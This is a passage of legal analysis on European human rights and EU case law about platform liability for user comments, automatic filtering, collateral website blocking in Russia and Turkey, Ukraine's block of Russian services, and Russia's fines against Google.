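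The Court's remark about filtering was an *obiter dictum*, something a court says in passing that is not part of the reason for its decision. Such a remark does not bind later courts, although they may follow it. In the next paragraph of the judgment, the Court noted that no rule required automatic filtering and that Facebook offered no practical way to moderate comments before they appeared. It then asked what Sanchez could reasonably have done without such a tool. He could have read fifteen comments and deleted L.R.'s.

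The word "desirable" also does not impose a duty, and the sentence allows either filtering or moderation after publication, so a person who reads the comments each evening would satisfy it. Sanchez had argued that filtering would be undesirable in an "electronic democracy" and that a formal notice to the account holder would be better, so the Court may simply have been answering him.

The Registry's summary at the top of the judgment describes the desirable measure less carefully, as "moderation or prior filtering". The Court wrote "automatic filtering" and did not say that the software should act before publication. The difference matters because filtering before publication is a prior restraint and has to meet stricter requirements. A filter that checks comments after they appear and sends the worst to a moderator is a much milder measure.

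Facebook has since given page administrators tools to moderate comments before and after publication. A candidate in a similar case today would find it harder to argue that no filter was available. A national court might cite paragraph 190 to treat failure to switch on a filter as negligence, although the Court has never held this.

A filter probably would not have caught these comments in 2011, either. The judges called them "clearly unlawful", but most of the words were ordinary, including "mosque", "kebab" and "veiled women". The Court found hate speech only after considering the comments' general tone and immediate context, on a politician's wall during an election campaign. As in Delfi, a word list could not have assessed tone or context, and the Court did not say what kind of software it had in mind.

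### Zöchling: deletion on request may not be enough

Less than four months later, the Court repeated the remark in *Zöchling v. Austria* (2023). Christa Zöchling was a journalist at a well-known Austrian news magazine. A smaller online portal, written by volunteers, published an article about her with her picture. One reader commented that he had printed out the picture and shot her in the face, and encouraged others to do the same. Another regretted that there were no longer any gas chambers.

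The comments had been up for about twelve days when Zöchling asked the portal to remove them. It did so within hours, blocked the two users and later gave her their email addresses. The email providers refused to identify the users, so she could not sue them. She sued the portal's publisher and won at first instance, but the Vienna Court of Appeal rejected her claim. It held that the publisher had acted promptly on her request and had no obligation to monitor every comment.

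A Committee of three judges found a violation of Article 8, which protects private life and here had to be balanced against the portal's freedom of expression. The Vienna court had cited Delfi but had not applied its factors. It had not considered that the comments incited violence, that readers had been abusing Zöchling under the portal's articles for a year, or that the portal described unlawful comments only as "undesirable". The Committee also criticised the Vienna court for not considering what the portal could have done to prevent such comments, and recalled there that the Court had called automatic filtering desirable in Sanchez.

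Zöchling widens the duty somewhat. The Court had allowed a state to hold a portal liable for failing to remove hate speech unprompted in Delfi, but in Zöchling it found a state at fault because its courts had excused a portal too readily. Tuchtfeld (2023), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, interprets the judgment as creating a positive obligation to penalise platforms that do not remove illegal hate speech on their own initiative.

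That interpretation probably goes too far. The violation, as Tuchtfeld also acknowledges, was a procedural failure to weigh the two sides' interests. The Court refused to compensate Zöchling for financial loss because it could not speculate about the outcome of a proper balancing exercise. The Vienna court could apparently have considered all the factors and still decided for the publisher.

In practice, though, a portal's lawyers will now want some evidence of preventive measures, such as a filter, because a court may ask about them whenever the comments amount to hate speech. A formation that is supposed to apply only settled law has thus turned a passing remark by the Grand Chamber into something for national courts to consider.

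### Pătraşcu: a clear law has to come first

The European Court of Human Rights' *Alexandru Pătraşcu c. Roumanie* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion, but on a different question. Pătraşcu, an opera blogger, had criticised about 400 people at the Bucharest opera who had signed a petition against foreign colleagues. Readers added insults on his Facebook page, and a soprano and a conductor sued him without first asking him to remove anything.

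Each Romanian court gave a different reason for holding him liable for his readers' comments. The court of first instance compared him to a television presenter whose guests start insulting people. The appeal court treated Facebook's terms of use as a "local custom" that obliged him to censor comments. The highest court cited Delfi and classed him as a content provider who had to delete disparaging comments once the claimants had sued him.

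The Strasbourg Court unanimously found a violation of Article 10. The Romanian civil code contained a general rule against wrongfully harming others. It did not specify whether the holder of a Facebook page had to monitor comments, when that duty would begin, or what the holder should do about an unlawful comment. The French courts had at least defined a "producer" before the events in Sanchez, but no established Romanian case law existed to guide Pătraşcu.

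The judgment limits what a state can do under a vague law, including at least as strictly where the law would impose a duty to filter, but leaves the clear-law duty no narrower than before. The Court found that the interference was not prescribed by law, so it did not examine whether the interference was necessary. It summarised Sanchez over several paragraphs without mentioning the remark about filtering, which it neither withdrew nor qualified.

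ARTICLE 19's *Facebook user shielded from liability* welcomes the result but regrets that the Court did not reconcile it with the earlier case law on users' liability. ARTICLE 19, a free speech organisation, had intervened in the case with Digital Security Lab Ukraine. They argued that liability would in practice force users to monitor their pages constantly, and that opponents could post hateful comments on activists' pages to make the activists liable. The Court did not address these arguments in its reasoning on the readers' comments.

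### The critics and the victims

Before the Grand Chamber ruled, Kupsch (2021), in *Watch Your Facebook Comment Section!*, objected that the Chamber judgment in Sanchez made criminal liability possible for ordinary users as well as politicians, and called on the Grand Chamber to correct or clarify it. The Grand Chamber clarified that ordinary users have fewer duties, but it did not exempt them. Van de Kerkhof (2023), in *Sanchez v France*, describes the final judgment as an expansion of intermediary liability.

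Tuchtfeld criticises the filter more directly. He argues that the Court showed a "surprising lack of knowledge" of the controversy about such systems. People use insults as friendly greetings and emojis as codes, and can disguise even a death threat so that only those who know the conversation understand it. He also defends notice-and-take-down on principle, because it lets people speak first and answer for it afterwards. He compares a filter to a police state that tries to prevent every offence, though he accepts filtering in extreme cases such as child sexual abuse material.

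The argument about context is the stronger of the two. Even a court can easily misjudge words by overlooking their context, as happened in Pătraşcu. The applicant had called the petitioners "four hundred chimpanzees who have learned to sign", and the Romanian appeal court objected to his "zoological references". The Strasbourg Court found a separate violation over his own posts, partly because the appeal court had not considered whether such phrases were permissible exaggeration in a public debate. A classifier that scores each sentence separately might well make the same mistake thousands of times a day.

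The comparison with a police state is less persuasive, at least as a criticism of what the Court wrote, because a filter that finds comments after publication does not stop anyone from posting them. It does, however, remove the need for a complaint, which Tuchtfeld regards as an important safeguard.

But the best argument for the Court's position is that relying on complaints is hard on victims. Zöchling had to discover for herself that someone was urging people to shoot at her picture. The comment was public for almost two weeks before the portal deleted it, and she had nobody to sue. States also have duties towards people in her position. In Ilareva and Others v. Bulgaria (2025), the Court faulted the authorities for not responding effectively to threats and hate speech on Facebook against human rights defenders.

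The duty in Ilareva concerns the police and prosecutors, and a state can meet it by identifying and punishing the people who wrote the comments. It does not imply that anyone must scan everyone else's comments. The facts of Zöchling support a narrower measure. Readers had abused the same woman under the same portal's articles for a year, so the portal could have closed the comments on the next article about her or assigned someone to read them. Either step would have protected her better than a word filter and interfered with far fewer people.

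### The rule against general monitoring

The Council of Europe's standards are more cautious about monitoring than the Court was in Sanchez. In point 1.3.5 of Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2, on internet intermediaries, the Committee of Ministers says that states should not, directly or indirectly, impose a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor, by automated means or otherwise, content that they merely give access to, transmit or store. Elsewhere in the recommendation, the Committee notes that automated tools have a limited ability to assess context, and asks intermediaries to provide human review where appropriate.

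Taken literally, the Court's remark does not conflict with the Committee's position, because the Committee tells states what not to require, while the Court only said that automatic filtering by hosts or account holders would be desirable. They would conflict if a national court awarded damages against a host for having no filter. Other hosts would then have to install one to avoid liability, which looks like the indirect obligation that the Committee warned against. A state could reply that the host did more than "merely" store the comments, as Estonia successfully argued about Delfi.

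The rule is binding in EU law, where Article 15 of the e-Commerce Directive, now Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, prohibits member states from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store. EU law does allow more specific orders. In Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may order Facebook to remove posts identical to one already found unlawful, and posts with essentially the same message. However, the order must not require Facebook to assess for itself whether the equivalent posts are lawful.

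That exception suits software that looks for copies. The filter in paragraph 190 of Sanchez would have to identify new comments as "clearly unlawful", which requires the kind of independent assessment that the Luxembourg court ruled out. An EU state that required ordinary hosts to use such a filter would probably break EU law, even if the Strasbourg court accepted it. The Luxembourg court's case law on upload filters, covered in the next section, allows more for copyright. The Convention also binds 19 states outside the EU, where the ban on general monitoring does not apply as EU law.

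### How far Luxembourg has moved

The EU's rule now protects fewer services than it seemed to when the Grand Chamber decided Sanchez. Russmedia, decided on 2 December 2025, concerned an advert that an unknown person had placed on a Romanian online marketplace, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court of Justice held that the operator was responsible under data protection law for the personal data in the advert. The operator had to identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's consent.

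Radlanski explains in *CJEU's Russmedia decision expands platform controller duties under GDPR* that the hosting exemption did not help the operator because the CJEU kept data protection duties strictly separate from the rules on intermediary liability. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Russmedia platforms responsible for personal data in advertisements*, the judgment may lead to a shift from notice-and-take-down towards checks before publication. The judgment concerned adverts on a marketplace, and it is unclear how much of it applies to a comment on a Facebook wall. But a comment about someone's religion or sex life also contains sensitive data, so the reasoning could extend quite far.

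On 16 June 2026 the Court of Justice limited the hosting exemption. One of the joined cases concerned Coyote System, a driving assistance service that passes on users' alerts about roadside police checks. France wanted to stop it from relaying alerts that could disrupt serious criminal investigations. According to Sousa (2026), in *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability*, the Court held that a provider exercises control over users' information if its algorithm determines how and in what order the information is passed on. Such a provider may lose the exemption. The law firm Simkins reports in *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026) that it also loses the protection of the ban on general monitoring.

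Lawyers disagree about what this means for social media, which rank almost everything. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* argues that basic recommendation and indexing remain neutral, because the Court cited its earlier YouTube ruling with approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, is more worried. Its *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026) accepts that the case was about traffic alerts but points out that the reasoning is not confined to them, and argues that "control" has never had such a broad meaning.

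A month later, on 16 July, the same court ruled on gambling advertising on YouTube. Google had reviewed a creator's channel before accepting it as a commercial partner. The Court held that such a review may prevent Google from relying on the exemption, according to Newman (2026), in *Google's commercial partnership review may void YouTube liability shield, ECJ says*.

The July ruling gives platforms a reason to examine content less closely, because those that look more closely may lose protection. The Digital Services Act reduces this problem by providing that voluntary, good-faith checks for illegal content do not by themselves end a host's exemption. That provision does not cover reviews done for business reasons.

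These rulings remove defences, but none of them orders a social network to scan every post. A state that wants compulsory filtering still has to pass a law and justify it under Article 10 of the Convention. But the interveners in Pătraşcu relied on the EU ban as a central protection for free expression, and that argument becomes weaker in Strasbourg if the ban no longer protects the largest platforms.

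### Accuracy and responsibility for mistakes

No Strasbourg judgment specifies what share of hate speech a filter should catch, how many lawful comments it may delete, or whether its operator must measure either figure. The phrase "clearly unlawful" in Sanchez suggests that software should delete only the plainest cases and leave the rest to people, but this is an inference.

The Court also hasn't said who is responsible when a filter removes lawful comments. Suppose that Facebook's software deletes a harmless comment about a mosque from a candidate's wall. The commenter has a much stronger complaint against the state if a statute required the filter than if Facebook chose to install it. The outcome is uncertain if no statute mentions filters but a host installs one because the national courts have made it liable for unlawful comments it misses. The government would call the deletion a private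 decision, and the commenter would answer that the liability rule had caused it.

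## Kharitonov v. Russia: lawful sites blocked by mistake

In late December 2012, readers in several parts of Russia told Vladimir Kharitonov that they could no longer open his website, Electronic Publishing News. The site had covered the e-book business since 2008, and nobody had accused it of breaking the law. Kharitonov checked the public blacklist of Roskomnadzor, the Russian telecoms regulator, and found his site's IP address on it. The federal drug control agency had wanted to block another website at the same address, "The Rastaman Tales", a collection of folk stories about cannabis.

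Both sites rented space from DreamHost, an American company that keeps many websites on one server. These sites have different domain names but share an IP address, the number other computers use to find the server. A reader's browser sends its request to that address and includes the domain name, which the server uses to pick the right site. An internet provider that blocks the IP address cuts its customers off from every site on the server. This causes collateral blocking, in which lawful content becomes unavailable because it shares an address or service with the content the authorities were targeting.

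According to the Russian government, the block lasted until March 2013. The Moscow courts rejected Kharitonov's complaint, holding that Roskomnadzor had acted within its powers, and did not consider the block's effect on his site. The Constitutional Court told him that his dispute was mainly with his hosting company. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found violations of Article 10 and of Article 13, the right to an effective remedy. It awarded him 10,000 euros, plus costs.

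His problem was very common. The European Information Society Institute, a Slovak organisation that intervened in the case, said that Russia was blocking about 6.5 million internet resources in June 2017, 97% of them collaterally. Kharitonov gave a lower figure of 3.9 million lawful sites for October that year. The Court did not reconcile the two figures and referred only to "millions". The institute also pointed out that the owner of a banned site could redirect its domain name to somebody else's IP address, and Russian providers would then block that person's site instead.

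### What the Court required

Russia argued that it had followed Russian law. Roskomnadzor had warned DreamHost in Russian and English, and added the IP address to the blacklist only when the company had not removed the stories after five days. The Court accepted that the regulator had followed the letter of the statute, but asked whether the statute protected people in Kharitonov's position.

The first problem was the legal basis. The statute allowed the authorities to block sites with certain kinds of banned content, but Kharitonov's site had none. He also could not have avoided the block by behaving differently, because he did not control the other sites on the server and any other shared host would have exposed him to the same risk. The Court therefore held that the law was not foreseeable in its effects.

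The Court also criticised the failure to warn the people whom the block would affect. The online blacklist gave the date, number and legal ground of each decision, but not its text, the reasons for it or any information about appeals. Kharitonov never saw the order that had blocked his site, because the Moscow courts refused to make the authorities produce it.

Russian law did not require Roskomnadzor to assess the side effects of blocking, or even to check whether other sites used the same IP address. A reverse IP lookup, a common online tool, would quickly have listed them.

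Finally, there was no proper judicial review. No court or other independent body had approved the block, and the judges who later heard Kharitonov's complaint did not consider whether it was necessary to block every site at that address.

The Court concluded that an agency that orders a block must ensure that the block "strictly targets the illegal content and has no arbitrary or excessive effects", however it is carried out. It therefore held Russia responsible for the result, although Russia had argued that private internet providers implemented the order. Kharitonov had said that the law let these companies choose between blocking a domain name and blocking an IP address, and that he would have had to sue more than 3,500 of them.

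The Court considered the defects together, so the judgment does not show whether any one of them would have been enough for a violation. A state might be able to justify blocking a dangerous page before a judge has seen the order, for example, if a court reviewed it the next day. Never checking who else used the IP address would be much harder to justify.

Three of the seven judges agreed with the result but thought the statute itself was acceptable. In their view, parliament did not need to regulate technical methods in detail, and Roskomnadzor had exceeded its powers by blocking a site that nobody had asked it to block. On that view, Russia could have complied with the judgment by changing its administrative and judicial practice, without amending the statute. But the Russian courts had just upheld that practice, so the majority had good reason to want the safeguards written into the law.

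The Court decided three other Russian cases on the same day. Voorhoof (2020), in *ECtHR*, distinguishes collateral blocking from "excessive" blocking, where the authorities block a whole site because of a single page or file, and from the wholesale blocking of media outlets. In *Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020), a case of excessive blocking, the authorities blocked an entire website over one prohibited item and kept it blocked even after the item was gone. A social network that deletes a whole account because of one post does something similar, although the Convention applies directly only if the state is responsible for the deletion.

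### Yıldırım, Cengiz and the danger of acting first

The Court first set out these principles in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). Yıldırım published his academic work on a website he had made with Google Sites, a service for creating and hosting web pages. In June 2009 a criminal court in Denizli ordered a block on another Google Sites page, whose owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The telecoms directorate said it could block the page only by blocking all of Google Sites. The next day the criminal court extended its order to the whole service, and Yıldırım lost access to his own site.

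Yıldırım's site was already online, but the Court still called the block a prior restraint because Turkey had imposed it before any judge had ruled on whether the offending page was unlawful.

One reason the Court gives for its strictness about prior restraints is that news is a "perishable commodity", which can lose all its value if publication is delayed even briefly. The facts of Yıldırım's case suggest another reason, which is that a temporary block can last for years if there is never a trial. Turkish law required only "sufficient grounds to suspect" an offence, and the block was supposed to last until the criminal case ended or the content was removed. Yıldırım told the Court that the prosecution had been dropped in March 2011 because nobody could identify the page's owner, but that he still could not open his own site in April 2012. Without a verdict on whether the content is unlawful,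 the law that authorises the block has to set its limits.

Turkish law did not provide the tight limits and effective judicial review that the Court requires. Yıldırım had suggested blocking only the address of the offending page. The Denizli court had relied on the directorate's recommendation without checking whether a narrower method existed, and Turkish law did not require it to check. The Court found a violation of Article 10.

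In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), too, the lack of a more precise tool did not excuse the state. A Turkish court had ordered YouTube blocked over ten videos, and the service remained unavailable from May 2008 until October 2010. The government said it had no technology for blocking individual pages on foreign websites. The Court replied that no statute had allowed the Turkish courts to block all of YouTube.

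In March 2015 Turkey amended the law to permit blocking a whole site when it is technically impossible to block only the offending content. The Court mentioned the new provision without ruling on it. After Kharitonov, such a provision would not be enough by itself, because a state must also have safeguards against excessive effects.

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, in a separate opinion in Yıldırım, listed eleven minimum criteria for a blocking law, including a time limit, reasons, notice to the people affected and an appeal to a court. The other judges did not adopt the list. But he also wrote that an indiscriminate block which affects lawful content as a side effect can never be an adequate measure. The Chamber in Kharitonov used nearly the same words when it called such blocks arbitrary.

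### Boyarov: why the users of Russian services lost

The Court has been less receptive to people who merely use a blocked service. In May 2017 Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, signed a decree imposing sanctions on more than 400 Russian individuals and companies. The decree required Ukrainian internet providers to block the search company Yandex, the email service Mail.ru and the social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki. Four users complained to the Court, and in *Boyarov and Others v. Ukraine* (2026) a Chamber declared all their complaints inadmissible.

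One applicant, a former military officer with no account on either social network, wanted to keep in touch with relatives and friends in Russia. The Court regarded this as private communication outside the scope of Article 10 and rejected the complaint. Another applicant's complaint failed on the same ground because he had said little more than that the decree violated his rights "as an internet user".

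A third applicant said he had 20,000 followers on VKontakte, which might have made his case the strongest. He lost because he had not pursued his appeal to the Ukrainian Supreme Court. He said he could not afford the court fee because his religious beliefs prevented him from earning an income. The Strasbourg Court noted that he had not explained how he supported himself.

The Court examined only the fourth complaint in depth. The applicant, a lawyer and human rights activist, said he had used the blocked services to publish legal analysis and build his reputation. He did not say how many followers he had before the block or how his work had suffered. The Court had accepted in Cengiz that YouTube was unique, but it found these services comparable to others. The lawyer by now also had his own website, a Facebook page and channels on TikTok and Telegram. He had continued to open his blocked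 accounts, apparently through a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around a national block by connecting through a server elsewhere. Ukraine did not punish people for getting around the block.

In RFE/RL Inc. and Others v. Azerbaijan (2024), the Court had held that the availability of VPNs did not significantly reduce the effect of a block. The Court distinguished that case because the applicant was a news outlet whose own site the authorities had blocked. This distinction works for someone who only wants to read. It is less convincing for someone who publishes, because a VPN lets the writer reach the page but does not bring back the readers. By the Ukrainian security service's own figures, the number of VKontakte users in Ukraine fell from 15.9 million to 5 million. The lawyer's argument would have been stronger if he had shown how much of his audience he lost.

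The Court also gave weight to the war, saying it would be ready in principle to accept that the conflict "might make exceptional policy choices necessary". It noted evidence that the Russian state and its security services essentially controlled the blocked services, that people had used them to share the locations of Ukrainian troops, and that Ukraine's requests to remove harmful content had failed. However, it repeated that blocking an entire website is an extreme measure, and it did not apply the three-part test to the decree.

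Ukrainian officials have claimed more for the decision than this. According to UNN's *ECtHR declares complaints about blocking Russian internet services in Ukraine inadmissible*, the Ministry of Justice said the Court had recognised the restrictions as proportionate and necessary. Interfax-Ukraine's *ECHR decision on legality of blocking Russian social networks* (2026) reports that Poroshenko, now a member of parliament, called the decision an argument for banning Telegram. But such a ban would remove one of the alternatives the Court mentioned when it rejected the lawyer's complaint.

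Kharitonov was in a much better position than the Ukrainian users because he could show exactly what he had lost, and the Russian authorities had no objection to his site or to DreamHost's other customers. Someone who loses a post to a compulsory filter would have a similarly specific complaint. After Boyarov, though, they would be wise to keep a copy of the post, a record of its likely audience and an explanation of why publishing it elsewhere was not good enough.

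### From blocked addresses to filtered posts

An IP block applies regardless of what a site contains. A filter is more precise because it checks each post, but on a large service even a low error rate affects many people.

Suppose users write 10 million posts and 0.1% of them are unlawful. A filter catches 95% of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones, and the service removes every flagged post. These rates are illustrative and do not describe any particular product.

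| | Unlawful posts | Lawful posts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Written | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Removed | 9,500 | 99,900 | 109,400 |
| Left online | 500 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,600 |

Only about 9% of the posts the filter removes are unlawful, mainly because far more posts are lawful than unlawful. If *p* is the share of posts that are unlawful, *t* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of lawful posts that it wrongly flags, the share of removals that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

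Catching every unlawful post would raise the share of correct removals only slightly, to about 9%. To make half of the removals correct, the developers would have to cut the share of lawful posts wrongly flagged from 1% to just under 0.1%. A law that sets a target only for catching unlawful posts could therefore make matters worse, since the easiest way to meet it is to flag more posts of all kinds.

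The user's lawyers could argue that 91% of the removed posts were lawful, which is not far below the 97% that the intervener in Kharitonov gave for collateral blocking in Russia. The government's lawyers could reply that 99% of lawful posts stayed online, whereas an IP block cuts off every site at the address. Both statements are correct, and the Court has never said which figure matters more. It would probably have to consider both before deciding whether a filter was "indiscriminate".

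The requirements from Kharitonov also apply differently to a filter. Notice is easier, because the platform knows who wrote each post and can message them automatically. Assessing side effects would mean testing the filter on a sample of posts that people had already classified and counting the lawful ones it flagged. This is more work than a reverse IP lookup, but without it, a state does not know how much lawful speech it is suppressing.

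The legal basis for mistaken removals is harder to establish. A statute that requires platforms to remove incitement to violence does not authorise them to remove a film review. On the reasoning of the three concurring judges in Kharitonov, each mistaken removal might therefore have no basis in law, even if the statute were perfectly clear. The majority's approach would put more pressure on parliament to write safeguards against mistaken removals into the statute.

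Judicial review is the hardest requirement to meet, because no court could promptly hear 99,900 complaints. It would be more realistic for a judge to review the order imposing the filter, including the filter's error rates, and for another independent body to deal with individual posts. Following Yıldırım, the judge should also ask whether a less far-reaching measure was available. In the example, one probably was, because a person spending ten seconds on each flagged post could check them all before removal in about 300 hours.

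The Council of Europe's Recommendation CM/Rec(2008)6 sets standards for filters. Under it, states should assess filters before and during their use and provide remedies, including suspension of the filter. They should introduce nationwide filtering only for specific and clearly identifiable content that a competent authority has found illegal. File matching could meet that condition if a court had already ruled on the file, but a classifier that looks for new unlawful posts could not, because no authority has ruled on them. In Yıldırım, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque quoted the recommendation at length, while the Chamber only listed it among the background materials.

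### How the EU's Court of Justice used the blocking cases

ARTICLE 19, which had intervened in Kharitonov, soon linked the judgment to the EU's discussions on filtering. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2020), its law and policy director, Barbora Bukovska, said the Court had given a reminder of the minimum safeguards for blocking technology. Less than two years later, the EU's Court of Justice relied on the Strasbourg cases in its ruling on copyright upload filters.

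Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes content-sharing platforms liable for protected works that users upload without permission. To avoid liability, a platform must, among other things, make its best efforts to keep out works that copyright holders have identified and to stop removed works from reappearing. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul these duties, arguing that platforms would use algorithms to decide what was unlawful and block it before anybody had seen it.

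In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), case C-401/19, the Court of Justice accepted much of this description and held that platforms would in practice have to check uploads in advance. Whether this requires automatic filtering depends on how many files users upload and what kind of material needs protection (Quintais, *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights*, 2022). IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the Court of Justice saw no valid alternative to automatic tools for platforms that do need filtering.

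The Court of Justice cited Cengiz and Kharitonov for the principle that freedom of expression protects the means of spreading information as well as its content. Filtering uploads restricts one of those means, so it limits the right and needs justification. The Court of Justice also cited Yıldırım for the principle that prior restraints require a particularly tight legal framework.

It then held that a filter which might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content, and could therefore block lawful communications, would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The Strasbourg cases explained why filtering needs strict safeguards, but this requirement, the most important safeguard, came from the Court of Justice's own earlier cases. In Scarlet Extended (2011), for example, it had ruled out an order that would have made a Belgian internet provider filter all its customers'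 traffic for pirated works.

The Court of Justice nevertheless upheld Article 17, because it found enough safeguards in the directive. Platforms must not block lawful uploads, and they cannot be required to block material if they would need an independent legal assessment to know it was unlawful. Users must also remain free to upload parody and pastiche, as SCL's *Court of Justice dismisses Polish Government’s action against Article 17* explains.

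Pastiche shows how difficult this can be for software. EMR's *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Media Services* (2026) summarises the Pelham judgment of April 2026, which concerned a sample from a track by the German band Kraftwerk. The Court of Justice held that pastiche includes works that are noticeably different from the original and engage with it in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue. It is enough if someone who knows the original can recognise the dialogue. A matching program can detect the sample, but that does not settle whether the new track is lawful. Its mistakes will therefore fall mostly on the parodies, quotations and tributes that the law protects.

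EFF, the American digital rights group, criticised the Court of Justice for not banning upload filters altogether, arguing that platforms facing liability will inevitably rely on software that makes mistakes. The judgment is hard to apply literally, because every practical filter makes some mistakes and the Court of Justice did not say how many it can make and still distinguish "adequately" between lawful and unlawful uploads. But an annulment would have left platforms free to keep using filters voluntarily, without the directive's ban on blocking lawful uploads. The judgment at least gives users a rule to rely on in a national court.

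The judgment interprets the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so it does not bind the Strasbourg Court. The Court could still use it, much as it summarised Scarlet Extended among the background materials in Yıldırım.

### Is a filter a prior restraint?

The Court has not ruled on a filter imposed by law. In Kharitonov, Russia argued that all states provide for some filtering and cited foreign laws against child sexual abuse material, but the Court did not discuss the argument. The Court also quoted a warning, from a paper by the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, that blocking software is inherently likely to block some lawful sites and miss some unlawful ones, but did not rely on it in its reasoning.

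There is a strong case that a compulsory filter is a prior restraint if it checks posts before they appear. The state is using software to stop people from publishing posts that no judge has found unlawful. Delaying a post can also do as much harm as delaying a newspaper, especially if the post calls people to an event, as in Kablis. The Court of Justice has already applied the Strasbourg principles on prior restraint to upload filters.

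A government could reply that a filter only enforces a ban that parliament has already passed, whereas an official censor may have wide discretion over what the public can read. This is persuasive for exact copies of a video that a court has found unlawful, at least if nobody is reusing the video for journalism or research. It is much less persuasive for new posts, because a ban on incitement does not determine which posts are incitement, and the filter classifies them before any court can.

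Another objection is that the author of a blocked post can usually rewrite it or publish it elsewhere, while Yıldırım lost access to his entire site. This difference affects how serious the restriction is, but not when it happens. Governments could also cite Sanchez, where the Grand Chamber remarked that some automatic filtering would be desirable, although it did not endorse a legal duty to filter posts before publication.

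Filters that act after publication are harder to classify. In Yıldırım the Court called the block a prior restraint because it came before a ruling on the merits, even though the pages were already online. If the same reasoning applied to every post, a platform that promptly deleted a threat after a complaint, as the law required, would also be imposing a prior restraint. The Court would probably want to avoid that result, and the moment of publication is the most natural place to draw the line.

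Whether a filter counts as a prior restraint affects how strictly the Court would examine the law, but the Court could accept a prior restraint if its legal framework were tight enough. A government could also lose even if it persuaded the Court that its filter was not a prior restraint, because the reasoning in Kharitonov about collateral effects did not depend on that classification.

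## Google v. Russia: fines for refusing take-down requests

In Kharitonov's case, internet providers carried out Roskomnadzor's order and his site became inaccessible. A large platform is better placed to refuse official demands, as Google did in *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025). Russian courts fined it hundreds of millions of euros for leaving political videos on YouTube. They also ordered it to restore a pro-government television channel it had suspended, and set a penalty for delay that doubled every week. A Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that both measures violated Google's own rights under Article 10.

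### Requests, deadlines and fines

Russia's Information Act allows the authorities to have certain kinds of content removed, including calls for extremist activity or unauthorised public gatherings, and untrue "socially important" information that could endanger people or public order. When the Prosecutor General's Office decides that a page contains such content, Roskomnadzor sends the host a take-down request. The owner of the site or platform then has 24 hours to remove the content.

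The Court mentioned the 24-hour limit but did not say whether it was too short. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2* (2018), which the Court quoted, warns that "inappropriately short timeframes" can encourage the removal of legal content. The Recommendation also provides, in a point the Court did not quote, that a state should normally get an order from a court or another independent authority before demanding a removal. The judgment therefore leaves open whether a prosecutor can start the process.

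The Memorial Human Rights Defence Centre's *Rule 9.2 Submission on the implementation of individual and general measures* (2026) cites Russian media reports that services removed almost 1.3 million items at Roskomnadzor's request in 2025, or about 3,500 a day across all services. A lawyer can probably watch a handful of videos in a day, but a company asked to remove even a small share of these items would struggle to consider each one properly within 24 hours.

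In December 2020, after Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube had refused to remove political speech, Russia introduced fines for ignoring take-down requests. The fine for a first refusal was up to 4 million roubles, or up to 8 million for some kinds of content, such as calls for extremism. For repeat offences, a court could fine the company up to a fifth of its annual revenue.

In the first half of 2021, Google LLC, the American company that runs YouTube, complied with the take-down requests it thought legitimate and refused those aimed at political speech. It received several fines of 3 to 8 million roubles, each less than 100,000 euros. In September Roskomnadzor sent eight more requests. Google blocked five of the videos or channels in Russia, but refused to block two videos and a channel. One of the two videos criticised the government's handling of COVID-19 and supported the opposition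 politician Alexei Navalny.

A Moscow justice of the peace then fined Google LLC 7.2 billion roubles, about 87 million euros. This was 5% of the roughly 144 billion roubles in combined Russian revenue of Google LLC and several "affiliates" that were not parties to the case. Google LLC accounted for only 40 million roubles of that total, so the fine was about 180 times its own Russian revenue. The judgment neither explained why the affiliates' revenue counted nor discussed freedom of expression.

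After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Roskomnadzor demanded that Google block Navalny's channel and independent reporting on the war, and Google again refused. In July 2022 the same justice of the peace decided that the earlier fine had not had "the desired effect" and imposed a new one of 21 billion roubles (about 360 million euros), this time 10% of the combined revenue.

The Russian authorities collected the first of these fines from a different company, Google Russia. One Moscow court justified this by calling Google Russia a "de facto representative office" of Google LLC. Another held that the Russian courts had jurisdiction over Google LLC because it had no representative office in Russia.

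The people who had posted the five blocked items were not applicants, so the Court did not consider what they had lost. De Naeyer (2025), in *Bye, Bye, Appleby?*, argues that these items show how effectively a government can silence its critics by pressuring private companies, a practice known in the United States as "jawboning". The judgment does not describe the content of the items, so Google may have thought that some of them were unlawful. But the users who posted them would have struggled to challenge a decision Google made under threat of a fine, and De Naeyer reasonably concludes that platforms should at least tell users when a government is behind a removal.

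### The order to restore Tsargrad TV

The second complaint arose after Google suspended the YouTube and Gmail accounts of Tsargrad TV in July 2020, citing US sanctions. The channel belongs to K.M., a Russian businessman whom the EU, the United States and Canada had sanctioned for supporting separatists in eastern Ukraine and the annexation of Crimea. Tsargrad sued in Moscow, although its contracts required it to sue in California or England.

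The Moscow City Commercial Court ruled for Tsargrad in April 2021. It held that foreign sanctions had no force in Russia, and that Google had not explained why it waited six years after the first sanctions against K.M. to act, or given the 60 days' notice its own contract required. The court ordered Google to restore the accounts or pay 100,000 roubles a day, with the daily amount doubling every week and no upper limit.

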